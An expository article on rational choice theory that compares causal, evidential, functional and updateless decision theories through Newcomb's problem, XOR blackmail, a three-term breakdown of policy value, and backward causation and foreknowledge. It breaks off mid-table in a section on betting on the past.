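# Retrocausal effects, being predicted, commitments and cross-branch effects as sources of value in rational choice

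## The decision problem and the main theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what her options would lead to. Most decision theorists evaluate a choice by its expected results. In some cases, though, a choice seems better or worse than its later consequences alone would make it. Someone may have predicted the choice and acted on the prediction before the agent chose. The agent may have publicly committed to the choice in advance. The rule she follows may have benefits in circumstances she never encounters. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should count such gains, and much of the disagreement is about what she should assume when she compares how things would go under each option.

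### Acts, states and expected utility

An agent facing a decision can choose among several acts but is unsure which of several states the world is in. The act and the state together determine the outcome. Utility is a number that measures how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act leads to it.

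*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 20%. A dry walk has utility 10 without an umbrella and 8 with one, while a wet walk has utility −5 without an umbrella and 2 with one. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and that of taking it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so the walker should leave it at home.

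The umbrella has no influence on the weather, which keeps the calculation simple. Dominance is the principle that one should prefer an act that does better than its rival in every state. A student misapplies it when she reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, because she treats the result as fixed when her studying affects it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. It assigns utilities of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without study and −2 to failing without it. The expected utility of studying is then 0.1, and that of not studying is −0.6.

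The weights therefore have to be probabilities of the states *if* she performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is an act, and the sum runs over the states S. The rival theories all accept a formula of this shape but disagree about what the "if" means, because an act can be evidence for a state without helping to produce it. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a coin of unknown bias lands heads, which is evidence that the next toss will land heads too but does not cause it to.

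### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that forced philosophers to address the question, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to them in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, meaning someone who acts on a forecast of what the agent will do, has already prepared the closed box and left. It contains the million if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if the predictor forecast two-boxing. In the usual version, the forecasts are right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The agent knows all this, and her utility corresponds to the money she receives.

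| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the "if" as the "given that" of ordinary probability theory. The agent supposes that she has learned which act she performs, and asks how confident she would then be of each state:

EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

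P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together, divided by the probability of A. A follower of EDT picks the act that would be the best news. One-boxing would be excellent news, since it is strong evidence that the million is there. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) writes out the sums:

One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

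Causal decision theory (CDT) directs the agent to the act that she can expect to cause the best results. She asks what would happen if she were to perform it, letting only the effects of the act vary. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) × U(A and S)

The operator "do" works like a hand reaching into the agent's picture of the world. It sets the act to A, recalculates everything that the act causes, and leaves the rest as it was. Above all it blocks any inference from the act back to whatever produced it. The closed box got its contents before the agent chose, so the probability that it is full stays the same under both acts. Call that probability *p*:

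One-boxing: *p* × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out better by exactly 1,000 for any value of *p*. The agent doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is, or even have an opinion about what the box holds.

Pearl's operator is one of several ways to make the causal reading exact. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested that the weights should be the probabilities of statements such as "if I were to take one box, the box would be full". Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a theory on that suggestion, separating an act's value as news from its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. Lewis preferred to put the causal facts into the states. Each state is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts, and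 she weights each hypothesis by its unconditional probability. All these versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Defenders of two-boxing often imagine a friend who has looked inside the closed box. Whether it is full or empty, the friend would advise taking both boxes. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the argument, the agent can follow this advice without hearing it, or even without having the friend. One-boxers answer that those who take one box nearly always leave with a million and those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. This raises the separate question of whether doing better shows that a choice was rational. Another attraction of EDT is that it does not need the notion of cause, which philosophers have found hard to define.

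The two theories conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the forecasts are right with probability *q*, one-boxing has an evidential value of 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*, so EDT favours one box whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005. Gallow's book review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* describes a version with a predictor who is right 60% of the time, and the two theories still recommend different choices.

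Not everyone accepts that EDT recommends one box. Gallow reports that José Luis Bermúdez, a contributor to the volume, thinks a realistic agent can gather all the readily available evidence about the forecast before she chooses. Her act then gives her no new evidence, so P(S | A) equals P(S), and EDT and CDT agree. Also, an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero, which leaves its value undefined in the evidential formula. The figures of 990,000 and 11,000 apply to an agent who still thinks both acts are possible and has no better evidence about the forecast than the act itself.

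According to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### Policies, branches and judging ex ante

So far the agent has learned nothing between facing the problem and choosing. In many decisions, though, she first observes how some uncertain matter turned out. A branch is one complete way events may unfold, such as the course of events after a coin lands heads. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make, so with two possible observations and two acts there are four policies. To judge a policy ex ante is to evaluate it from the agent's standpoint before she learns which branch she is in.

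A choice can look good ex ante and bad afterwards. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the recent theory took shape, gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice loses 20 if Bob steals and another 50 if she carries out the threat. Bob can tell whether she would retaliate, and he steals with probability 0.05 if she would and 0.9 if she would not. Ex ante, her expected loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 if her policy is to let theft go and 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 if her policy is to retaliate. On the branch where Bob steals, however, she loses 70 if she retaliates and only 20 if she lets it go.

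Followers of CDT and EDT both first update their beliefs on what they have observed, which is called conditioning, and then choose the best act still available. If Alice follows either theory and nothing else depends on her response, she lets Bob off.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. The agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. An accurate predictor stands to the agent roughly as one calculator to the other. Writing F(x) for the output of her procedure on the input x, which includes what she has observed, one can put the theory in the same form as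 before:

FDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(F(x) = A)) × U(A and S)

In Newcomb's problem the prediction changes along with F(x), so the values are again 990,000 and 11,000 and she takes one box. FDT agrees with EDT here, but the two theories differ when a correlation does not involve any modelling of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, a follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes because the lesion does not depend on what her procedure outputs. FDT still has a major unsolved problem. A procedure yields its actual output by logical necessity, so an agent who considers a different output must reason about what would follow from an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no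 general method for working out which facts would change.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to a forum post by Wei Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai pictured the agent as a program that receives an input and must return an output. Whatever it returns, every other program that calls it, or that contains a logically equivalent piece of code, will run accordingly, and the agent weighs all those consequences by her prior beliefs. She does not first discard the possibilities that her input has ruled out. In the later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally, she ranks whole policies. Put in terms of branches, the value of a policy *f* is

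UDT: EU(*f*) = Σ P(B if *f*) × U(B)

with the sum running over every branch B, including those she now knows she is not in. She finds the best policy and then does whatever it prescribes for what she has seen.

Ranking policies instead of single acts fixed a problem in earlier theories. Suppose that someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and asks her to choose $10 or $20. She receives the amount she chooses only if she would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If she ranks single acts and expects that she would have chosen $10 in the other case, she will choose $10. If she ranks policies, which specify a choice for each result of the toss, she will see that always choosing $20 pays $20, always choosing $10 pays $10 and the two mixed policies pay nothing, so she will choose $20.

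FDT and UDT thus differ from the older theories in what the agent takes to depend on her choice and, separately, in whether she conditions on her observations before choosing.

| | What varies with the choice | What the agent does with an observation |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Only what the act causes | Conditions on it, then chooses an act |
| EDT | Whatever the act is evidence for | Conditions on it, then chooses an act |
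| FDT | Whatever depends on the output of her decision procedure | Treats it as an input to the procedure, without conditioning |
| UDT | Whatever the policy is evidence for, logical facts included | Looks up the act that the best policy assigns to it |

Whether to rank policies by prior beliefs and whether to count only what they cause are separate questions, and one could answer yes to both. The closed-box version of Newcomb's problem tests only the question about causation, because the agent sees nothing that bears on the prediction. If she looks inside and finds the million, a follower of EDT will take both boxes, as a follower of CDT would.

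### Four sources of gain

Apart from its ordinary later effects, a choice may get its value from retrocausal effects, being predicted, commitments, or cross-branch effects. These sources often occur together, and telling them apart requires a formula that adds up a policy's results branch by branch. However, each has a familiar example.

A retrocausal effect is any way in which earlier events on the agent's own branch depend on her present choice, usually because someone predicted that choice. Suppose a landlord who reads people well let her a flat last month because he foresaw that she would pay the rent today. If she had been going to default, he would have turned her away. The name does not imply that she literally causes the past.

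People also gain more generally from being predicted. Lenders offer good terms to a woman with a reputation for paying her debts because they predict that she would repay a loan.

A binding commitment removes or penalises later options, so the later self does not choose freely. A general who burns the bridge behind his army removes its option to retreat, and an enemy who sees the bridge burning may decide not to fight.

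Last, a cross-branch effect is a difference that the agent's choice makes to what happens on a branch she is not in. Suppose a farmer with a good harvest gives grain to a neighbour whose crop was ruined by hail. The neighbour judges character well and helps only those who would have helped him. The farmer may never get any grain back, but on the branch where the hail fell on her fields instead, the neighbour helps her through the winter because she has the same policy of giving there.

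## Telling the four sources of gain apart

### A formula with three terms

Take one situation in which the agent may have to choose. Let *p* be the probability, judged ex ante, that she ever reaches it. Let A (no longer an act, as it was earlier) be her expected utility if she does reach it, and B her expected utility if she does not. Her policy is then worth

V = *p*A + (1 − *p*)B

Suppose she considers changing what she would do in that situation. Write 0 for her old policy and 1 for the new one. All three quantities may differ between the two, and changing them in steps shows how much each contributes. First let A and B take their new values while *p* stays at p₀. This changes V by

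p₀(A₁ − A₀) + (1 − p₀)(B₁ − B₀)

Then let *p* move to p₁. Probability shifts from branches worth B₁ to branches worth A₁, which changes V by a further (p₁ − p₀)(A₁ − B₁). Adding the two steps gives

V₁ − V₀ = p₀(A₁ − A₀) + (p₁ − p₀)(A₁ − B₁) + (1 − p₀)(B₁ − B₀)

The A₁ − A₀ term is the effect from here on, which is how much better or worse things go after the choice. The p₁ − p₀ term is a retrocausal effect, because the choice bears on whether she gets into the situation. The B₁ − B₀ term is a cross-branch effect, because it concerns how things go in cases where the situation never arises.

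For example, suppose the new policy raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, lowers A from 100 to 90 and raises B from 20 to 30. The value of the policy goes from 52 to 66, and the gain of 14 divides as follows:

From here on: 0.4 × (90 − 100) = −4

Retrocausal: (0.6 − 0.4) × (90 − 30) = 12

Cross-branch: 0.6 × (30 − 20) = 6

An agent who conditions on having reached the situation and treats everything before it as settled compares only 100 with 90 and keeps the old policy.

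The division is partly conventional. If *p* changes before A and B do, the three terms are −6, 16 and 4, which also add to 14. The two orders agree whenever only one of the quantities changes.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2024) divides effects along the same lines in *UDT1.01*, a sequence of forum posts on making updateless decision theory practical to compute. The opening post, *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, attributes retrocausal effects to forecasts of what the agent *will* do, and cross-branch (or "acausal") effects to forecasts of what she *would* do in her present situation. Diffractor's first example of a retrocausal effect is Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert whom a driver rescues only if he foresees that she will pay him in town. She wants to make her situation in town more likely, because owing the driver money is much better than dying in the desert.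 In other cases the agent wants to make her situation less likely. The factor A₁ − B₁ is positive when the situation is good to be in and negative when it is bad.

Cross-branch effects can arise even if nobody tells the agent of a forecast. In a game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a High or Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *q* that the card is High, under a scoring rule that makes honesty best for him, and Alice loses *q*² dollars. Suppose she has drawn Low and Bob knows her policy. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 0.25 with either card. If her policy is to show only Low cards, she loses nothing now, but on the branch where she draws High, Bob infers the card because she doesn't show it, and she loses 1. The chance of drawing Low is 0.5 under both policies, so there is no retrocausal effect. Showing Low cards gains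 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 from here on and loses 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 on the other branch, a net loss of 0.25. Bob is still a predictor of a sort, because to interpret a hidden card he needs a view of what she would have done with a Low one.

### Keeping the other branches in view after an observation

An agent who conditions in the ordinary way retains A and discards *p* and B. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post in Diffractor's sequence, describes an update rule that retains all three. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's framework for agents who cannot settle on a single probability distribution over the environments they might be in. Such an agent considers a set of environments and scores each policy by its expected utility in the worst of them. When she observes a history *h*, she replaces each environment *e* with a pair:

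( P(*h*) · (*e* | *h*), P(not *h*) · E[U | not *h*] )

The left-hand part describes what happens from here on, scaled by the probability of getting here. The right-hand part is the expected utility that comes from never getting here. In the symbols above, she keeps *p* and (1 − *p*)B and scores an option at *p*A + (1 − *p*)B. Her later self therefore ranks the options exactly as her earlier self would have, a property called dynamic consistency.

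Each environment responds only to what the agent actually does, so within one environment neither *p* nor B depends on how she acts after *h*. But a different policy can make a different environment the worst case, with its own *p* and B, so the worst-case values can depend on how she acts after *h*. If changing her policy shifted the worst case from the example's old figures to its new ones, she would compare 52 with 66, whereas with an ordinary update she would compare 100 with 90.

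Diffractor matches the probability of getting here with retrocausal effects and the utility earned elsewhere with acausal ones, but the match is inexact. In the example, the cross-branch effect is 6, yet the utility earned elsewhere is 12 under both the old policy (0.6 × 20) and the new one (0.4 × 30), because under the new policy the agent does better elsewhere but is less likely to be there. The two quantities together give the right total, but finding the cross-branch effect requires comparing B itself across policies.

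The pair is attractive because it takes little memory to store. By Diffractor's estimate, recording how behaviour in every situation affects every other situation takes about |A| × |O|²ⁿ numbers, where |A| is the number of acts, |O| the number of possible observations and *n* the number of steps. Recording only how behaviour in later situations affects present expected utility takes about |A| × |O|ⁿ. With two acts, two observations and ten steps, the full record takes roughly two million numbers and the smaller one two thousand. An agent could learn from experience that refusing to reveal secrets tends to serve her well, without working out which situations benefit.

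### Where a gain falls and what creates it

Diffractor's algorithm also has a fourth term, which the original version lacked. It covers cases in which an earlier self expects her later self to choose badly because the later self will ignore the separate effects of early commitments.

It is usually better to wait before choosing. Suppose one of two acts will turn out to be worth 10 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Choosing now has an expected value of 5, while choosing after learning which act is good is worth 10. More generally, an agent expects to do at least as well by choosing later, as long as she trusts her later self's estimates and each act would be worth no less if she chose it later. This last condition fails against an opponent who can see commitments but cannot predict free choices, because a binding announcement now has effects that freely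 choosing the same act later would not have.

The worked example can also show what such a commitment is worth. Suppose that *p* and B change only if other people see the agent bind herself to the new policy. If she adopts the policy but stays free, she gets the new A of 90 with the old *p* and B, so her policy is worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48, which is 4 less than before. If she binds herself, it is worth 66, so binding is worth 18 more than merely intending to follow the policy. The three-term formula counts this 18 as 12 of retrocausal gain and 6 of cross-branch gain, because it classifies gains by where they fall and has no separate term for commitment.

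Two of the four sources of gain, retrocausal and cross-branch effects, therefore concern where a gain falls. The other two, prediction and commitment, concern why what happens there depends on the agent's choice. Any location can be combined with any explanation.

| | Someone predicts the choice | A binding commitment fixes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Retrocausal effect | Parfit's hitchhiker: the driver foresees that the traveller will pay in town, so he rescues her | The burnt bridge: the enemy sees that the army cannot retreat, so he does not attack |
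| Cross-branch effect | Counterfactual mugging: someone tosses a coin, asks for money on tails, and on heads rewards only those who would have paid on tails | The harvest contract: before the season, two farmers sign an agreement that whoever has a good crop will feed the other |

In the right-hand column, ordinary causation explains the connection between the later act and the earlier event. For example, the general burns the bridge, which makes both the enemy cautious and the army ready to fight if attacked.

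The gains and losses can be the same even when the dependence has a different source. Suppose hail is equally likely to ruin either farm, and a farmer loses 10 by giving grain and gains 50 by receiving it. On average, a policy of giving then loses 5 from here on and gains 25 on the other branch, whether the neighbour relies on a contract or on his reading of the farmer's character. But a follower of CDT would act differently in the two cases. She would sign the contract, because signing causes the neighbour to help her if she needs it. Without a contract, she would keep her grain once the hail had fallen on the other farm.

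Being predicted can also have ordinary later effects. Diffractor counts it as causal when someone in the future acts on what they think the agent did in the past, as lenders do when they look at a borrower's record.

### XOR blackmail and hidden facts

The formula can mislead an agent who does not separate facts that depend on her choice from hidden facts that do not. One example is the XOR blackmail problem ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two"), which first appeared in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015). In that version, an artificial agent that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known for his honesty and has access to the agent's source code then sends it a carefully worded message.

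Yudkowsky and Soares retold the story with a house. The owner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether the owner would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The letter explains all this. Suppose the risk of termites is 1%.

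| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | Letter comes; she loses 1,000 | No letter; she loses 1,000,000 |
| Policy of refusing | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter comes; she loses 1,000,000 |

A policy of paying has an average cost of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990, which is 990 more than the average cost of 10,000 for a policy of refusing. Yet a follower of EDT pays. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites and refusing would prove that it has, so she compares a loss of 1,000 with a loss of 1,000,000.

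If one applies the formula without separating the two columns, it reproduces her mistake. Moving from refusing to paying raises the chance of getting the letter from 0.01 to 0.99. It changes A from −1,000,000 to −1,000, and B from 0 to −1,000,000. The terms are:

From here on: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Retrocausal: 0.98 × 999,000 = 979,020

Cross-branch: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

The total of −990 is correct, but each term is absurd. Paying does not protect the house from termites from here on, and it does not bring termites to the house on another branch. The terms are so large because A and B average over houses with and without termites, in proportions that depend on the policy.

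The remedy is to apply the formula separately within each hidden state and then weight the results by the probability of that state. If there are no termites, a policy of paying brings on a letter that would not otherwise have come, which is a retrocausal loss of 1,000. If there are termites, paying would cost 1,000 from here on, but a payer never gets the letter, so a retrocausal gain of 1,000 cancels the cost. Weighted by 0.99 and 0.01, the effect from here on is −10, the retrocausal effect is −990 + 10 = −980, and the cross-branch effect is zero. XOR blackmail is therefore a retrocausal case, as Diffractor classifies it, and the owner benefits from not being someone who gets such letters when there are no termites.

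The usual defences of EDT do not help here. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", for example, holds that an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough learns nothing more from her act about its causes, so even EDT lets her smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in XOR blackmail the owner pays even if she knows herself perfectly and is sure that she will pay, because the letter and a refusal would together still imply termites. Before any letter arrives, however, the same owner would value a policy of refusing 990 more than a policy of paying, and would gladly bind herself to refusing.

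Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse, but for different reasons. Suppose a refuser has received the letter and has termites, and is asked what would have happened if she had paid. A follower of CDT answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made an error. A follower of FDT answers that the letter would not have come, but that she would still have had termites.

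Hidden facts that depend on the choice need different treatment. In Newcomb's problem with the closed box, the agent reaches the choice under either policy, so *p* is 1 and the formula counts the whole difference between 990,000 and 11,000 as the effect from here on. To find the retrocausal part, we have to treat "facing a full box" and "facing an empty box" as different situations. One-boxing gives up the visible $1,000 in both, so the effect from here on is −1,000. It also raises the chance of the full box from 0.01 to 0.99, a retrocausal gain of 980,000. A follower of CDT would object that her act cannot raise that chance, and would treat the contents of the box as she treats the termites.

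### Which facts depend on the choice

The formula doesn't settle this dispute, because p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities *if* she adopts each policy, and the theories disagree about how to interpret that "if". The payoffs don't settle it either. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion have the same payoffs. In both, the agent can take a sure $1,000, and something outside her physical control determines whether she also gets $1,000,000. The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent and an exact psychological copy of her choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, has these payoffs too. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

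The three problems differ in the causal structure behind the correlation. The lesion causes both the love of smoking and the cancer, the predictor has a model of the agent, and the twin runs the same decision procedure as the agent. One can therefore classify problems by both payoff table and causal structure, and theories by whether the hypothetical intervention is on the act itself or on something further back, such as the agent's disposition or decision procedure.

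*Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems* (1987) had already divided Newcomb problems by causal structure. In standard problems the predictor genuinely forecasts the decision, while in non-standard ones she interferes with the decision to make her forecast come true. The paper claims that cases of genetically influenced choice are equivalent to the non-standard kind, and that causal theories and their rivals, once properly qualified, disagree only about genuine prediction. If so, the smoking lesion gives no reason to prefer CDT to EDT.

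A more exact way to draw these structures comes from MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. A mechanised graph adds a further node behind each variable, which sets how that variable responds to the things that influence it. Behind the decision D stands the decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, which explains why the prediction matches the act although neither causes the other. The main theories then differ in which node they use and how they use it:

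EDT: E[U | D = *d*, observations]

CDT: E[U | do(D = *d*), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = *d̃*)]

CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act carries no information about the prediction. FDT intervenes on the rule, which affects the prediction. FDT also uses a different notion of cause, under which changing the rule changes it in every system that runs the same code.

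MacDermott and colleagues separate two choices that FDT makes at once. A theory may be evidential, causal or functional, and either "updateful" (it picks an act after conditioning on observations) or updateless (it picks a rule without conditioning), which gives six theories. They distinguish the six using the twin prisoner's dilemma and a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts the million in a box only if she predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full.

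| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Only the updateless theories recommend taking one box when the million is in plain sight. In the three-term formula, an updateful theory compares only the values of A, which are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both. An updateless theory also counts the change in *p*. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box loses 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from here on and gains 0.98 × 999,000 = 979,020 retrocausally. This gain is real provided that the prediction depends on the agent's rule. The same figure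 was illusory in XOR blackmail because the termites do not depend on the rule in that way.

Updateless CDT accepts that proviso without any new notion of cause, because the rule comes before the prediction in the graph. It still defects against the twin, because the agent's rule does not cause the twin's. An intervention leads to cooperation only under the functional notion of cause, which is harder to test. An experimenter could estimate the probabilities that updateless CDT requires by randomly assigning decision rules to people and recording how they fare. But the functional notion requires one to know what would change if a procedure gave a different output everywhere, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody knows, even in principle, how to discover this by experiment. Updateless EDT needs only observed correlations, and they think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT,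 since the two seem to differ only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

Mechanised graphs also help with a puzzle about agents who see a prediction before they act. Suppose an agent resolves to take one box if and only if the million is missing. If the predictor fills the box whenever she expects one-boxing, this agent will prove her wrong every time, so assuming that she is accurate leads to a contradiction. The graph then contains a loop, in which the act influences the prediction and the prediction influences the act. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by having accurate predictions depend on the decision rule and never on the act. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. This agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

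## Choices that affect the past

People who say that a choice affects an earlier event may mean that the choice causes the event, that the event would have been different if the agent had chosen differently, or only that the choice is evidence about the event. Suppose Maria always lends money to friends who ask, unless they have cheated her, and today she lends some to Tom. Her lending is evidence that Tom has never cheated her. One could also say that if she had refused him, he would have to have cheated her before. But nobody thinks that refusing him would have caused him to cheat her.

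These claims have different consequences for choice. CDT counts the earlier events that an act causes, and EDT counts those it is evidence for. The claim that the past would have been different is harder to assign to one theory, because many causal decision theorists define CDT in terms of counterfactuals. If those counterfactuals let the past vary with the act, CDT will count the difference even where nothing in the present causes it.

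### Backward causation and the bilking objection

The philosopher Michael Dummett imagined a tribe whose young men prove their courage by hunting lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home. Meanwhile the chief dances to make them brave, and he keeps dancing for the last two days, when the hunt is over. Suppose that in the tribe's experience the men have been brave when the chief danced to the end and cowardly when he stopped early.

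Even though the men have already either been brave or not, it doesn't follow that the chief has no reason to keep dancing. The argument that the rest of his dance is unnecessary if they were brave, and useless if they were not, makes the same mistake as a student who thinks studying is wasted effort because he will either pass or fail anyway. It works only if the dance cannot affect what the men did, which is the point in dispute.

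The bilking objection is more serious. To bilk is to cheat, here by breaking the link between the supposed cause and its effect. Suppose a messenger runs ahead and reports that the men were brave, and the chief then stops dancing. The rest of his dance cannot have made them brave, because it never took place. Or suppose the messenger reports that they were cowards, and the chief tries to dance anyway. If he manages it, dancing does not guarantee courage, and enough trials of this kind will destroy the correlation. If something stops him every time, the men's courage seems to be what enables him to dance, which is ordinary causation from earlier to later.

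The objection assumes that the chief can find out what happened before he acts. Dummett concluded that the chief can keep his belief only if he gives up the idea that he can learn, independently of his intentions, how the men behaved. So the objection rules out backward causation only where an agent can reliably check for the effect first and then decide whether to produce the cause.

CDT lets everything an act causes vary, including past events, since it does not require causes to come before their effects. If dancing on the last two days really raised the probability of earlier courage from 0.5 to 0.9, a follower of CDT would value the dance for that increase. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, points out that CDT likewise recommends taking one box in versions of Newcomb's problem where the choice affects the prediction, and that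 such versions appear in Nozick's original paper.

### Choosing with foreknowledge

Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, examines agents with foreknowledge, meaning information about future events that those events caused. Gallow calls any source of such information, such as a time traveller or a crystal ball, an oracle. Because the information arrives before the events that cause it, foreknowledge involves backward causation, and an agent can try to bilk it by preventing the foretold events.

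Suppose an agent may take either $1 or $100, and an oracle has announced that she will take the $1. Gallow thinks she should take the $100. As she begins to lean toward the $100, she gains evidence that the oracle was wrong or that she has misremembered the announcement. If she takes the $1 after all, she may have known that she would, but the choice was still irrational, just as a weak-willed person can knowingly choose badly. If she had chosen the $100, she would not have known that she would take the $1.

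People easily infer "this will happen whatever I do" from "this will happen". In one example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a would-be smoker that her lungs will blacken. The philosopher Reuben Stern thinks she may as well smoke. Gallow replies that if she smokes and dies, her smoking both made the announcement true and killed her, and that she would have lived had she refrained.

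The answer is less clear when the announcement does not reveal the choice. A pauper about to go into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would cost her life savings. The oracle tells her that she will survive. Let her life be worth 100 and her savings 10, and let *c* be her confidence that she will buy the armour. On Gallow's version of CDT, the two options are worth

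Buying: 90 + 10*c*

Not buying: 110 − 90*c*

Buying is better if *c* is above 0.2 and worse if it is below. If she expects to buy, she should think the armour will probably save her life. If she expects not to buy, she should think she will survive without it, and that buying it would lose her the savings and expose her to a 10% risk of death. So under CDT, she should do whichever she expects to do. Gallow considers this a fault in CDT, though one that also arises with ordinary predictions, and thinks she should buy the armour whatever she expects to do.

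An act can affect what an oracle said without affecting what the oracle was talking about. Suppose Santa has already wrapped a toy for one of two sisters and a lump of coal for the other. The elder is about to put a decorative sticker on one of the gifts, and the oracle tells her that the gift she chooses will contain the toy. Putting the sticker on her own gift is then excellent evidence that she will get the toy, but it does not change what Santa wrapped. Her choice affects only whether the oracle's statement is true, and thereby what the oracle says. CDT therefore rates the two choices equally.

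Christopher Hitchcock has proposed that an agent should first work out what her act would cause and only then take the foreknowledge into account. If the toy is worth 100, putting the sticker on her own gift has a value of 100 under his rule, and putting it on her sister's has a value of 0. Gallow objects with a case in which the younger sister chooses, wants the elder to have the toy, and would have to pay $90 to put the sticker on the elder's gift. Under Hitchcock's rule, she should pay if the elder's having the toy is worth $100 to her. Someone who could see through the wrapping would regard the $90 as wasted, whichever gift held the toy. Defenders of two-boxing make the same argument using a friend who has looked inside the closed box, so Gallow's objection is unlikely to persuade one-boxers.

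Foreknowledge also shows that CDT can give the wrong recommendation if it relies on chances. An agent can pay $50 for a ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but the oracle has said that it will land tails. If CDT used the coin's 50% chance of heads, it would value buying the ticket at $25 and recommend buying it, even though she knows it will lose. Gallow avoids this by holding fixed everything causally independent of her choice, including how the coin will land, so that buying the ticket is worth −$50.

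### Betting on the past

Holding fixed what the agent cannot affect causes problems when those facts determine what she will do. Arif Ahmed devised one such case, Betting on the Past. Kment uses it in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* to argue for a change to CDT. The agent must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the universe yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that she takes Bet 2.

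| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins 10 | Loses 1 |
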